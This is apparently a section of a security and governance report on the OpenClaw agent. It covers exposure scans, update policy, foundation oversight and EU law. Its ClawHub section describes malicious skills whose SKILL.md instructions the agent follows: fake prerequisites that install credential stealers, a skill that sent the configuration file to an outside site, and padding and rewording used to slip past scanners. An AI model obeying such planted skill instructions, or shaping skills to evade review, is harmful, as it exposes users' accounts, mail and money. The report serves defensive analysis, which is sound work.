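The total is 180,000 if ZoomEye found every installation that Shodan did, and 245,000 if the two services found none in common, which is very unlikely. Cyera lists the two figures separately. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* treats them as a range from 65,000 to 180,000, which avoids double counting but may set the upper limit slightly too low.

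Even a single scan can list the same machine more than once. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Scans can also miss machines. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that there was no reliable public count of installations behind Cloudflare, which can hide a server's own address.

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between the February peak and the end of March, but the whole fall could be due to a difference in search method. CyberDesserts searched only port 18789, OpenClaw's usual network port, and three neighboring ports. In Hunt.io's data, only 47.3% of installations used port 18789, and most of the rest used the ordinary web ports. If the same share applied to SecurityScorecard's 135,000 installations, about 64,000 would have been on port 18789, almost exactly the number CyberDesserts found. This explanation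 would not hold if SecurityScorecard also searched only those ports.

CyberDesserts is right that a closed port doesn't show that anyone installed a fix. Someone who hides the gateway from the internet drops out of the count but may still be running January's code. An exposed gateway may also be up to date. Cyera counted exposed machines after the maintainers had fixed the Claw Chain flaws, but doesn't say how many had the fixed version.

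These scans provide little information about people like the freelancer. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to hosting or cloud companies. A gateway on a laptop normally accepts only local connections, so a scanner can't detect it.

OpenClaw's maintainers could get better figures by asking users to let the gateway report only its version once a week. Users who agreed would probably be more careful than average, so the results would somewhat overstate how quickly people update. Even so, the maintainers would learn whether a typical user installs a fix within two days or two months.

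### How long attackers wait

Users have little time to install a fix once a flaw is public. Verma, Patel and Dulude report in *The Industrialization of Botnets* that networks of hijacked machines now exploit flaws within hours of disclosure. Their operators watch public vulnerability lists and keep attacking old flaws that people haven't fixed. The research mainly concerns devices such as routers, but an exposed gateway is just as easy to reach. CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March, 9,993 internet addresses were probing port 18789, which OpenClaw uses, and that the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use that port too, so not all of the probes were looking for OpenClaw.

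Open development also helps attackers, because once maintainers merge a security fix into the public code, anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out the flaw, even before the fix is released. During soak and beta testing, attackers can therefore know about the flaw while most users can't yet install the fix.

The tests are still worthwhile, since people would learn to avoid updating after a broken update. But the maintainers should prepare serious fixes privately and publish the code, the release and the advisory together. They could also send an urgent fix directly to the stable channel. OpenClaw's *Release channels* explicitly allowed this in the spring, and the October policy says only that releases "normally" go to beta first. The fix would still have to pass the soak tests, because the policy makes no exception for urgent fixes.

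### Should updates install themselves?

Automatic updates would help people who never check for new versions, but they would install a hijacked release just as readily. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how soon after release the updates are installed. For example, 100,000 copies of an agent could be updated in three ways. In the first two, each copy checks for updates once a day at a random time. In the third, half of the users who are still out of date update by hand each week.

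| Way of updating | Copies that install a malicious release available for 8 hours | The same, for 31 minutes | Copies without a genuine fix after 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, at once | 33,000 | 2,200 | 0 |
| Automatically, once a release is a day old | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By hand | 3,200 | 200 | 82,000 |

The 8 hours and 31 minutes roughly match Cline's unauthorized release and the first malicious version of Agent Framework. In this example, automatic updates with a one-day delay beat manual updates on every measure if someone detects the malicious release within a day.

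The updater would need to let urgent fixes skip the delay without letting an attacker do the same with a malicious version. It should therefore require a notice signed by two maintainers, using keys they keep separate from the publishing system. OpenClaw's signed tags don't provide this protection by themselves, because the project's publishing workflow checks them but users' computers ordinarily don't.

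The safety of updates can depend heavily on one signing key, as it did for OpenClaw's Mac app. The app uses Sparkle, a common tool that finds new versions and checks their signatures. In March, OpenClaw's release instructions included taking the Sparkle keys from a Dropbox backup folder if necessary. An attacker with access to that folder and permission to change one file in the main code might have been able to offer Mac users a malicious update with a valid signature. By May, the maintainers had moved Mac publishing to a private workflow, though outsiders can't see where they keep the key now.

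Updates can also break a working setup, and someone whose agent handles billing may not notice for days. This happened to some users after version 2.0. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* describes changes that stop an update when the program detects a known problem and make failed updates easier to recover from. An updater that installs new versions overnight needs both, and should also tell the user which version it installed.

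For a user who has connected a mailbox and a payment account, the safest default would be automatic updates on the extended-stable channel, with the one-day delay and the signed exception. Most of these updates would contain only fixes, so they would be less likely to break anything. Once a month the updater would have to move to a new release line, and it could let the user choose a time within the next few days. That would be much easier if the maintainers supported the old line until then.

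## Can a public registry of skills be reviewed?

OpenClaw's release tests don't cover the skills that strangers upload to ClawHub, such as one the freelancer might install to chase late payers.

When a task seems to match a skill's description, the agent gives the skill's main document, SKILL.md, to the model, which treats it as instructions. Any scripts in the skill run with the agent's permissions. An invoice skill can therefore tell the agent to search the freelancer's mailbox without needing a password, because the agent will send the freelancer's valid mail token with the request. Even a perfect review of OpenClaw's core wouldn't prevent this, since the gateway would be working as designed.

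Users normally approve a skill once, when they install it. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill then does. They cite a December 2025 demonstration that a skill for making GIFs could download and run ransomware.

### 341 malicious skills out of 2,857

The best-known count comes from the security company Koi (2026). Its researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent called Alex audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Yomtov validated every malicious finding, which should have removed most false alarms but wouldn't have caught malicious skills that the audit missed.

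A single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of them. Their professional-looking documentation listed false prerequisites that told the user to download a program or paste a command into a terminal. On a Mac, the command installed software that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. One of the other six posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside website.

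People don't choose skills at random, so the 72% chance that ten random skills would include at least one malicious one doesn't measure a typical user's risk. Attackers had also uploaded many near-copies of the same malicious skill under names like "wallet-tracker" followed by random letters. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, one account published more than 300 such skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* puts that account's downloads at almost 7,000, an average of fewer than 25 per skill. In most cases, a download did no harm unless someone then followed the skill's false instructions.

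The risk also depended on what a user was looking for. Koi counted 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, so people searching for those faced far more risk than people who installed one or two well-known skills. The freelancer would have had more reason to worry about the 17 fake tools that claimed to connect Gmail, Calendar and other Google services. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, because download counts can be faked. Before he joined OpenClaw, O'Reilly inflated the download count of a demonstration skill that contained a backdoor, and many users downloaded it.

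By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry of more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills found had more than doubled, while their share of the registry had fallen below 8%. At the end of May, ClawHub's own automated review classed 206 of 67,453 skills, or 0.3%, as malicious. The registry was probably much cleaner by then, but the two percentages come from different methods, so they can't show how much cleaner.

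### From week-old accounts to automated review

In early February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenClaw then added a way for users to report skills. Another researcher, Paul McCarty, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had contacted the team several times about 386 malicious skills, and that Steinberger had replied that he was too busy to deal with them. That was probably true, since Steinberger had been the only maintainer until January, but it meant that nobody was really in charge of a registry people used to extend software that had access to their accounts.

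Later that month, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs. It approved harmless skills, put warnings on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned them all daily.

In June, OpenClaw described a longer check that runs before a skill is published. VirusTotal, Nvidia's SkillSpector and a scanner for dangerous code patterns each examine the skill. ClawScan, an AI reviewer, then weighs their findings and the publisher's history and gives a verdict. Each published skill also gets a card that lists its origin and what it can do.

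The late November version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists ClawScan's analysis, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G scanner as parts of the public audit. It doesn't list VirusTotal, though ClawHub may still use it. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose. Users see one of four main results (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a separate risk level for how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that posts to social media may get "Review" and "Medium" without anyone suspecting its author.

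OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains what happens after publication. Signed-in users can report a skill, and ClawHub can hide it during an investigation. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn and later ban them. Publishers who lose access can appeal. However, ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills. If an invoice skill leaks the freelancer's token because its author was careless rather than malicious, he has to report the bug to that author, who may no longer maintain the skill.

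Some harmful skills still got through. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five on ClawHub between February and May. Two used the same false-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, which a scanner should have recognized by then. Another contained 22 MB of padding to get past the many scanners that skip very large files. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

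### What false alarms cost

In his spring post, Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. If each appeal took ten minutes, the team spent about 77 hours correcting the scanner's mistakes. The number of wrong warnings was surely higher, because some authors don't notice the label or don't bother to appeal.

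OpenClaw doesn't seem to have published a newer count of appeals, but it has published newer verdicts, which rated 25,504 skills, or 38% of the registry, as suspicious as of 31 May. If one in ten of their authors appealed, the team would need about 425 hours to answer them. Users also soon stop reading a warning that appears on more than a third of what they look at.

One common false alarm occurs when a skill reads the key for its own service and then calls that service. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills whose maintainers publish their scan results. Eleven skills had critical findings, and eight of those fit this pattern, which the maintainers had already identified as a false alarm. A legitimate payment skill also has to read a key and send it to a service, and a malicious one might differ only in the address that receives the key.

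### Scanners that rarely agree

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared the three scanners on the 67,453 skills:

| Scanner | What it mainly looks for | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware in files | 8% | 73% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 7% | 13% |
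| SkillSpector | Excessive or undisclosed powers | 49% | 7% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but in 82% of those cases only one did. All three flagged only 468. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, conclude that the scanners detect different dangers and that a registry needs several of them. That is plausible, since SkillSpector wasn't designed to find ordinary malware. But ClawScan assigned the "malicious" label with access to the scanners' results, so the last column can't show which scanner was right. It also can't show how many malicious skills all of them missed.

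Their examples show how hard it can be to judge a skill. One for controlling a Roku television device came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and did what it promised. ClawScan still marked it suspicious because the skill also accepted commands through Telegram, without clearly saying so or limiting who could send them. The warning was useful even though the maintainer meant no harm.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners with human judgment. Two annotators with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then settled their disagreements. An AI-based scanner had flagged 61% of the skills they thought needed review, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The annotators also thought that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed review. They were looking for any serious concern, not just malice, and the percentages apply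 to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. Even so, a clean result from all three scanners was weak evidence that a skill was safe.

Liu and colleagues got better results with their own scanner, which combines fixed rules with AI. On skills that people had labeled by hand, 86.7% of its warnings were correct and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. They collected skills from two other marketplaces in December 2025, and the scanner found at least one weakness in 26.1% of the 31,132 they analyzed. That figure isn't comparable to Koi's 12%, because their definition of a weakness includes careless habits, such as not fixing the version of a dependency. Only 5.2% of the skills had severe patterns that suggested malice.

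### One scanner and 10,000 skills

Even a scanner that catches most malicious skills can give mostly wrong warnings if malicious skills are rare. In tests described in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%) but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones (55%). The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all skills that are malicious, r is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches and f is the share of harmless skills it flags. For a registry of 10,000 skills, this gives:

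| Malicious skills in the registry | Correct warnings | False warnings | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (12%) | 1,095 | 4,840 | 18% |
| 100 (1%) | 91 | 5,445 | 1.6% |
| 30 (0.3%) | 27 | 5,484 | 0.5% |

In the middle case, moderators who spent ten minutes on each warning would need more than 900 hours to find 91 malicious skills. As the registry gets better at removing malware, each remaining warning becomes less likely to identify a malicious skill.

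Making the scanner less sensitive doesn't solve this. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested another configuration of Cisco's scanner, which flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of malicious ones. No detector in that comparison combined a high catch rate with few false alarms.

In the middle case, a skill that passes has about a 1 in 500 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 100. That holds only if attackers don't adapt. OpenClaw released *ClawScan* (2026) as open-source software in July, so an attacker can now test a skill privately and change its wording until it passes. OpenClaw was probably still right to release it, because researchers can now find its weaknesses and attackers could already experiment with the scanners ClawScan uses.

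### Four ways to run a registry

ClawHub already has some form of most of the obvious alternatives:

| Option | What it does well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Keeps recognizable malware from reaching anyone | Evasive skills, and content that changes later |
| Verified publishers | Makes impersonation and mass uploads harder | Careless authors and hijacked accounts |
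| Permissions enforced at run time | Limits the damage even if review fails | Misuse of whatever the skill is allowed to do |
| A small curated set | Lets people read every skill closely | Most of what users currently download |

Having people review every submission before it is listed would be too expensive. Xiong and Zhang's counts imply about 200 new skills a day between late June and mid-July. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 18 people working full time. The full workload would be larger because authors also release new versions. OpenClaw says it scans thousands of publishing events a day, and reviewing even 2,000 a day would take 175 people.

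Running each skill in a sandbox before listing it would catch more threats than reading it would. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study in which simpler scanners missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose threats lay in their instructions or in how their parts worked together. But a skill can change after it passes. Unit 42 found one that fetched its list of financial products from an outside website every time it ran, so its publisher could change what the agent recommended without submitting a new version. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers also copied skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, some of which may have come before the code was added.

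**Verified publishers.** ClawHub has a separate catalog of official listings. Checking identities would have made it harder for one account to publish 300 malicious skills, and a simple limit on uploads from new accounts would have helped even more. Names need protection too, as Underhill (2026) explains in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. An AI-written news brief, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, reports that 23 listings falsely used OpenClaw's or ClawHub's name. It says there was no evidence of malicious code and that ClawHub removed the listings within days. However, verification only establishes who published a skill, and the Roku example shows that a trusted author can still make a risky one.

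Liu and colleagues recommend enforcing permissions at run time, which would help the freelancer most. An invoice skill could declare that it reads unpaid invoices and saves drafts, and the gateway would refuse anything else while the skill was in use. Hardly any skills declare their permissions in a form that software could enforce. Xiong and Zhang looked for twelve kinds of powerful capability and found 153,986 instances, but only 450 came from formal declarations. They had to infer the rest from the skills' text.

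Enforcement is difficult because the model reads a skill along with the rest of its input. If a skill lacks permission to send mail but the agent has it, the agent can still follow instructions in the skill to send a message. The gateway would have to restrict the whole task, for example by giving it to a helper agent that has only the declared permissions. Broad permission requests would also weaken the system. About 58% of the readable skills showed signs of using a command line, and a user who grants command-line access outside a sandbox has in effect granted nearly all other permissions.

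Reviewing a small curated set of skills is practical because downloads are concentrated. The top 1% of skills, about 650, received 21% of all downloads. At two hours per skill, one reviewer would need about 33 weeks to review them, and would then have to check updates before users got them. Reviewing the top 10%, which received 47% of downloads, would take one person more than six years. Reviewers shouldn't choose skills by download count alone, since attackers can inflate it.

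OpenClaw could make such a set the default for agents connected to a mailbox or a payment account, and let users install other skills only with restricted permissions. Many useful skills would be left out, but their users could do some of the checking themselves. About 80% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset had no files besides SKILL.md, and the median document with a clean verdict was about 4,000 characters long. The freelancer can't review OpenClaw's code, but he can read two pages of instructions before installing a skill, and refuse any skill whose instructions involve downloading a program or pasting in a command he doesn't understand.

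## Does a foundation, paid staff or the law make anyone answerable?

If a bad release empties the freelancer's mailbox, he will want someone to explain what happened, fix it and perhaps pay for the damage. In early 2026 he could have turned only to Steinberger and a group of mostly volunteer maintainers. OpenClaw has since gained a foundation with paid staff, and a new European law has begun to impose duties on software makers. But it is unclear who in the foundation could overrule Steinberger, and most of the law doesn't apply until December 2027.

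### A charity with ten named employees

The OpenClaw Foundation is a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form for a US charity. A 501(c)(3) can't pay profits to owners and generally has to make its annual tax filings public. It isn't required to give users a vote or have its software reviewed.

When OpenClaw announced the foundation in July 2026, it named ten full-time employees. Six are engineers, and the others handle partnerships, finance, community and hiring. None has a security title, although Koc, now chief architect, told GitHub that he first got Steinberger's attention through security work. O'Reilly, who led the project's security plan, is not on the list. Users therefore can't tell from the announcement whether anyone is paid to be responsible for security.

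Paid staff are still an improvement, because an employer can assign dull work that volunteers tend to avoid. Partner companies also provide staff. Red Hat has a dedicated OpenClaw team that includes a core maintainer, and Tencent's full-time maintainers work on security, stability and ClawHub. These engineers answer to their own employers, who can move them to other work at any time.

Tencent's internal security team also has a direct channel for sharing vulnerabilities with OpenClaw. The announcement doesn't specify whether OpenClaw shares them with Tencent too. If it does, Tencent may learn of some flaws before users can install a fix, so the foundation should publish a list of who gets early notice.

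### "Peter keeps making the calls"

The foundation wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground for every model and lab. In the same announcement, it says that "Peter [Steinberger] keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Steinberger works for OpenAI, which is also a major donor, though the University of Michigan gives more. A spring copy of OpenClaw's contributor guide lists him as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking open-source term for a founder who has the final say. This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), an interview with Dave Morin, who helped set up the foundation, also said that Steinberger would keep control of the project's direction.

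OpenClaw is neutral in that it works with models from many companies, but neutrality in security decisions is harder to guarantee. If someone found a flaw in how OpenClaw signs in to OpenAI's models, the safest response might be to turn off that login for a week, just as OpenAI launched a product that depended on it. Steinberger would then have to decide against his employer's interests. Nothing suggests that he has mishandled such a conflict, and OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent. But the time he can spend on OpenClaw also depends on OpenAI. Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger* reported that he wrote in February that the company had made strong commitments to let him dedicate time to the OpenClaw community.

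Several other people could try to stop a release he wanted:

| Who | What they could do | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| The other employee who makes releases | Refuse to approve publication | Steinberger makes the technical decisions |
| The foundation's directors | Order the staff to stop | They may not control the project's GitHub and npm accounts |
| The npm registry's operator | Remove the package | It acts against malware, not careless code |
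| Another developer | Publish a safer copy of the code | Users would have to find it and switch |

Directors normally have the final legal authority over a US charity, so they are the most promising check. Press coverage of the launch mentioned a charter and a technical steering committee. OpenClaw's announcement mentions neither and doesn't list the directors. It mentions councils on agent identity, agent profiles, model testing and enterprise deployment, but none on releases or vulnerabilities.

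The foundation could settle most of this with one public page naming the people who can halt a release, someone without ties to OpenAI who decides when Steinberger has a conflict of interest, and the holders of the publishing accounts. Much smaller projects already publish some of this information. Dfetch's *Governance* says that one lead maintainer has the final say, makes the releases, and holds the publishing and signing credentials. Dfetch's users still depend on one person, but they know who it is and what that person controls.

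### A foundation run by rival companies

The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, set up a different kind of body for AI agents, the Agentic AI Foundation. The new foundation started on 9 December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Block contributed goose, an open-source agent and the founding project most similar to OpenClaw.

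The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists eight people from eight companies. The chair works for Amazon Web Services, and the others come from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify. The foundation says a technical committee, with one member from each company in the top membership tier, sets requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to join.

This structure makes it harder for one company to control the foundation, but the board doesn't run the projects. As zenvanriel, in *Agentic AI Foundation*, explains, it decides on budgets and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction and daily work. On the points that matter most for security, the two arrangements differ less than their boards do:

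| | OpenClaw | A project such as goose |
|---|---|---|
| Release approval | A designated person, under Steinberger's technical direction | Left to the project |
| Security contact | The project's published security policy | Left to the project |
| Succession | No successor named in the announcement | Companies can replace their people on the board, but the project's own leadership is a separate matter |

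So joining a multi-company foundation would give OpenClaw someone who could stop a bad release only if the project's own charter provided for it. The Open 3D Engine Foundation (2021), another Linux Foundation project, made a technical steering committee responsible for all technical oversight. If OpenClaw adopted a similar clause and filled the committee with people from several employers, a majority could overrule Steinberger on security. But companies that pay for seats have their own interests, and the freelancer wouldn't get a seat under either arrangement.

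### What $10,000 and three weeks of training buy

OpenClaw also took part in the fourth session of the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project receives $10,000: $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and 12 months. The course covers basic security, threat modeling, secure coding, AI security and vulnerability management. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, each project was also offered $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

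At $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours of an engineer's time. That would cover about a week of two-person reviews for OpenClaw's sensitive files, at the 15 changes a day estimated earlier. The training and contacts are therefore probably worth more than the cash. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, told GitHub that agents can do almost anything he asks and that he now knows what to ask for.

By the end of the session, OpenClaw had written an incident response plan, expanded its use of GitHub's security tools and improved its process for handling security problems. It had also audited its automated build jobs, which may be the most useful step, since a job of this kind exposed Cline's publishing tokens. But GitHub doesn't report how many faults the audit found or whether the maintainers now fix vulnerabilities faster.

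GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) counts 71 projects in the program's first two sessions and 67 in the third. Across all 138, the program led to 191 new CVEs, more than 500 fixed scanner alerts and more than 600 resolved leaks of passwords or keys, according to a summary by daily.dev. The resolved leaks are the best evidence of a benefit, because a thief can't use a revoked key. The CVEs average 1.4 per project and, like OpenClaw's advisories, don't show how many flaws remain.

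The participants may also have been unusually keen to improve, and some would have fixed these problems without the program. GitHub could measure the program's effect by funding 50 projects chosen at random from 100 suitable applicants. A year later, an outside team could compare how long the funded and unfunded projects take to fix a flaw and how many keys they have exposed. The unfunded projects could join the next session, so none would have to wait more than a year.

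### Do good practices lead to fewer flaws?

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes two widely used guides to good practice. Its Scorecard tool rates public projects from 0 to 10 by checking for practices such as code review, protected branches and a security policy. Its Baseline is a checklist that becomes more demanding as a project gains maintainers and users. Both can show that a project has adopted a practice such as code review, but not whether reviewers spend enough time on a change to understand it.

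Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend several of the same practices, including a public security policy, clear rules for reports and a written threat model. They base this advice on maintainers' experience, which is reasonable for a guide but doesn't show how many vulnerabilities each practice prevents.

Comparing vulnerability counts can even make good practices look harmful. For example, a careless project with 200 flaws would publish 20 advisories if outsiders found 10% of them. A careful project with only 100 flaws would publish 50 advisories if its fame and easy reporting process led outsiders to find half of them.

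A similar problem affects code-review coverage, the share of changes that someone besides the author has reviewed. Maintainers may review their riskiest code most thoroughly, so well-reviewed files could still have the most flaws. Projects that review everything may also have more money and more experienced programmers, which would make review look more effective than it is.

A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't work for OpenClaw either. Within about two months of announcing its foundation, the project released version 2.0 and published the results of an outside audit, while AI scanners were also improving. If advisories fell after July, nobody could tell how much of the drop was due to better governance. A fairer test would run the constant-effort scans suggested earlier on many projects before and after they adopted a practice, and on similar projects that didn't adopt it.

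### Three roles under European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the strongest new source of accountability. A person's or organization's duties under the act depend on their role. A manufacturer is anyone who develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The act covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, though that software can be free.

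A steward is an organization other than the manufacturer that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. People who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duties under the act, as the European Commission also explains.

| | Contributor | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | None | A documented security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting | Secure design, testing, security updates, documentation and reporting |
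| Maximum fine | None | Probably none | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | Never | 11 December 2027, on a literal reading | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest |

Manufacturers now have to report any vulnerability they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers also have to inform affected users.

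This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw. The January link flaw and ClawJacked probably wouldn't have triggered it, because neither had any reported victims. The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, which the European Commission takes to mean reasonable certainty after an initial assessment. But ENISA's reporting website doesn't yet record when that happens, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A company that leaves its security inbox unread, as Cline did, could be slow to become aware of an attack.

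Severe security incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, with a final report due a month after the 72-hour notice. The hijacking of Microsoft Agent Framework in November may be an early test of this duty to report. The framework is free, so the duty depends on whether Microsoft supplies it as part of a commercial activity, for example to sell other services. If it does, and if Microsoft learned of the attack on the day it happened, the final report would be due by about 20 December. Microsoft would have to describe the likely cause to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public.

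### Is the OpenClaw Foundation a steward?

The foundation appears to fit the definition of a steward, though this is an interpretation of the act, not a ruling by an authority. It pays engineers to maintain OpenClaw, and companies build commercial products on the code. Microsoft Scout, a set of agents for businesses, uses OpenClaw's technology, and Microsoft contributes improvements to the project. The EU's lawmakers gave regular contributions from a company that builds commercial products on the code as one sign that software is intended for commercial use. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that nobody had formally defined the steward's role before and that many questions remain open.

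The European Commission's guidance, summarized in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), treats software as the responsibility of those who publish it and have primary control over its development and releases. For OpenClaw, that may be Steinberger rather than the foundation. But the foundation could still be a steward, even if Steinberger makes every technical decision, because the definition of a steward depends on sustained support and keeping the project viable.

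Before the foundation existed, probably nobody had duties under the act for the free version, because Steinberger was giving the software away as an individual and only an organization can be a steward. The foundation gave the authorities an organization they can hold to account.

The foundation's duties would be light. It would have to document a security policy and show it to an authority that gave reasons for asking. It would have to report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, and severe incidents only if they affect systems it provides for developing the software. It might not have to report a hijacked release on npm, because it doesn't run npm.

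It is also unclear when stewards must begin reporting. The article on manufacturers' reporting duties took effect in September. A separate article extends some of those duties to stewards, but lawmakers didn't give it the same early start date, so read literally, it doesn't apply until December 2027.

The rule on fines is also oddly worded. It exempts stewards from fines for "any infringement", but only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, and the fine for failing to report is in paragraph 2. Under a literal reading, the foundation could owe up to €15 million for failing to report an exploited flaw. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the same exemption is supposed to protect small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour deadline. Their fine is also in paragraph 2, so a literal reading would leave them unprotected.

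Without fines, a European authority would have limited power over a US charity. Companies that sell products based on OpenClaw in Europe might put more pressure on the foundation, because they can be fined themselves.

### What a manufacturer would have to change

The foundation could become a manufacturer if it began charging for OpenClaw or used it to sell other services. According to Orrick, donations alone don't normally count as commercial activity, even when they exceed the project's costs. They might count if donors were in effect paying for access to the software or particular features.

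Several of OpenClaw's current practices would then need another look:

| What manufacturers must provide from December 2027 | OpenClaw in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure default settings | The sandbox and command approval are off |
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at release | Known flaws in dependencies never delay a release |
| Protection for stored data, for example by encryption | The secret store was unencrypted in September |
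| Security updates separate from new features, where feasible | Extended-stable releases do this, but regular releases generally don't |
| Fixes for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time | Each extended-stable line gets about a month |

These requirements depend on a risk assessment, so a mismatch isn't automatically a violation. Many known flaws in dependencies can't be exploited in practice. The difference in support periods is also smaller than it looks, because a manufacturer that has released substantially changed versions may fix only the newest one if users can move to it for free and without extra costs for their computers or other software. Monthly releases could therefore be lawful if someone keeps making them for years.

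A company that sells an installed product containing OpenClaw would face these requirements for its own product, whatever the foundation's status. It would have to check that the OpenClaw code didn't make the product insecure. It would also have to report any flaw it found in that code to the project and share any fix it had written. People who use the free version would benefit from those fixes. Software that runs only on a company's servers usually falls outside the act, so some commercial services based on OpenClaw might be exempt.

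The act wouldn't necessarily lead to an independent review. Makers of ordinary products can assess their own compliance, and only certain categories face stricter checks. The European Commission may set up voluntary programs for assessing open-source software, and lawmakers wanted users, companies and public bodies to be able to pay for an assessment. That would suit OpenClaw, because a government that has warned its citizens about the software could pay for one.

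### What the license leaves the user

OpenClaw uses the MIT license, which is common in open-source software. Under its standard terms, users get the software "as is", with no promise that it works or is safe, and the authors and copyright holders accept no liability for damage. If a flaw let a thief issue refunds from the freelancer's payment account, the freelancer would therefore have great difficulty recovering the money from the foundation or its volunteers.

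Such terms are reasonable for volunteers, since few people would give away code if they could lose their house over one mistake. The terms can't remove duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, but those duties are owed mainly to public authorities. A steward that fails to report a flaw doesn't automatically owe the freelancer compensation.

He would have a better chance against a company that sold him a product based on OpenClaw. He could rely on his contract. A separate EU directive also makes manufacturers liable, even if they weren't at fault, for some damage from defective products, including damage caused by missing security updates. Whether the directive covered his loss would depend on what he had lost and how he used the product.

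The MIT license helps if the foundation fails, because anyone may copy the code, repair it and publish a new version without asking Steinberger, OpenAI or the directors. The new maintainers wouldn't automatically get the OpenClaw name or its npm package, though, so the freelancer would have to find their version himself and decide whether to trust them with his mailbox.
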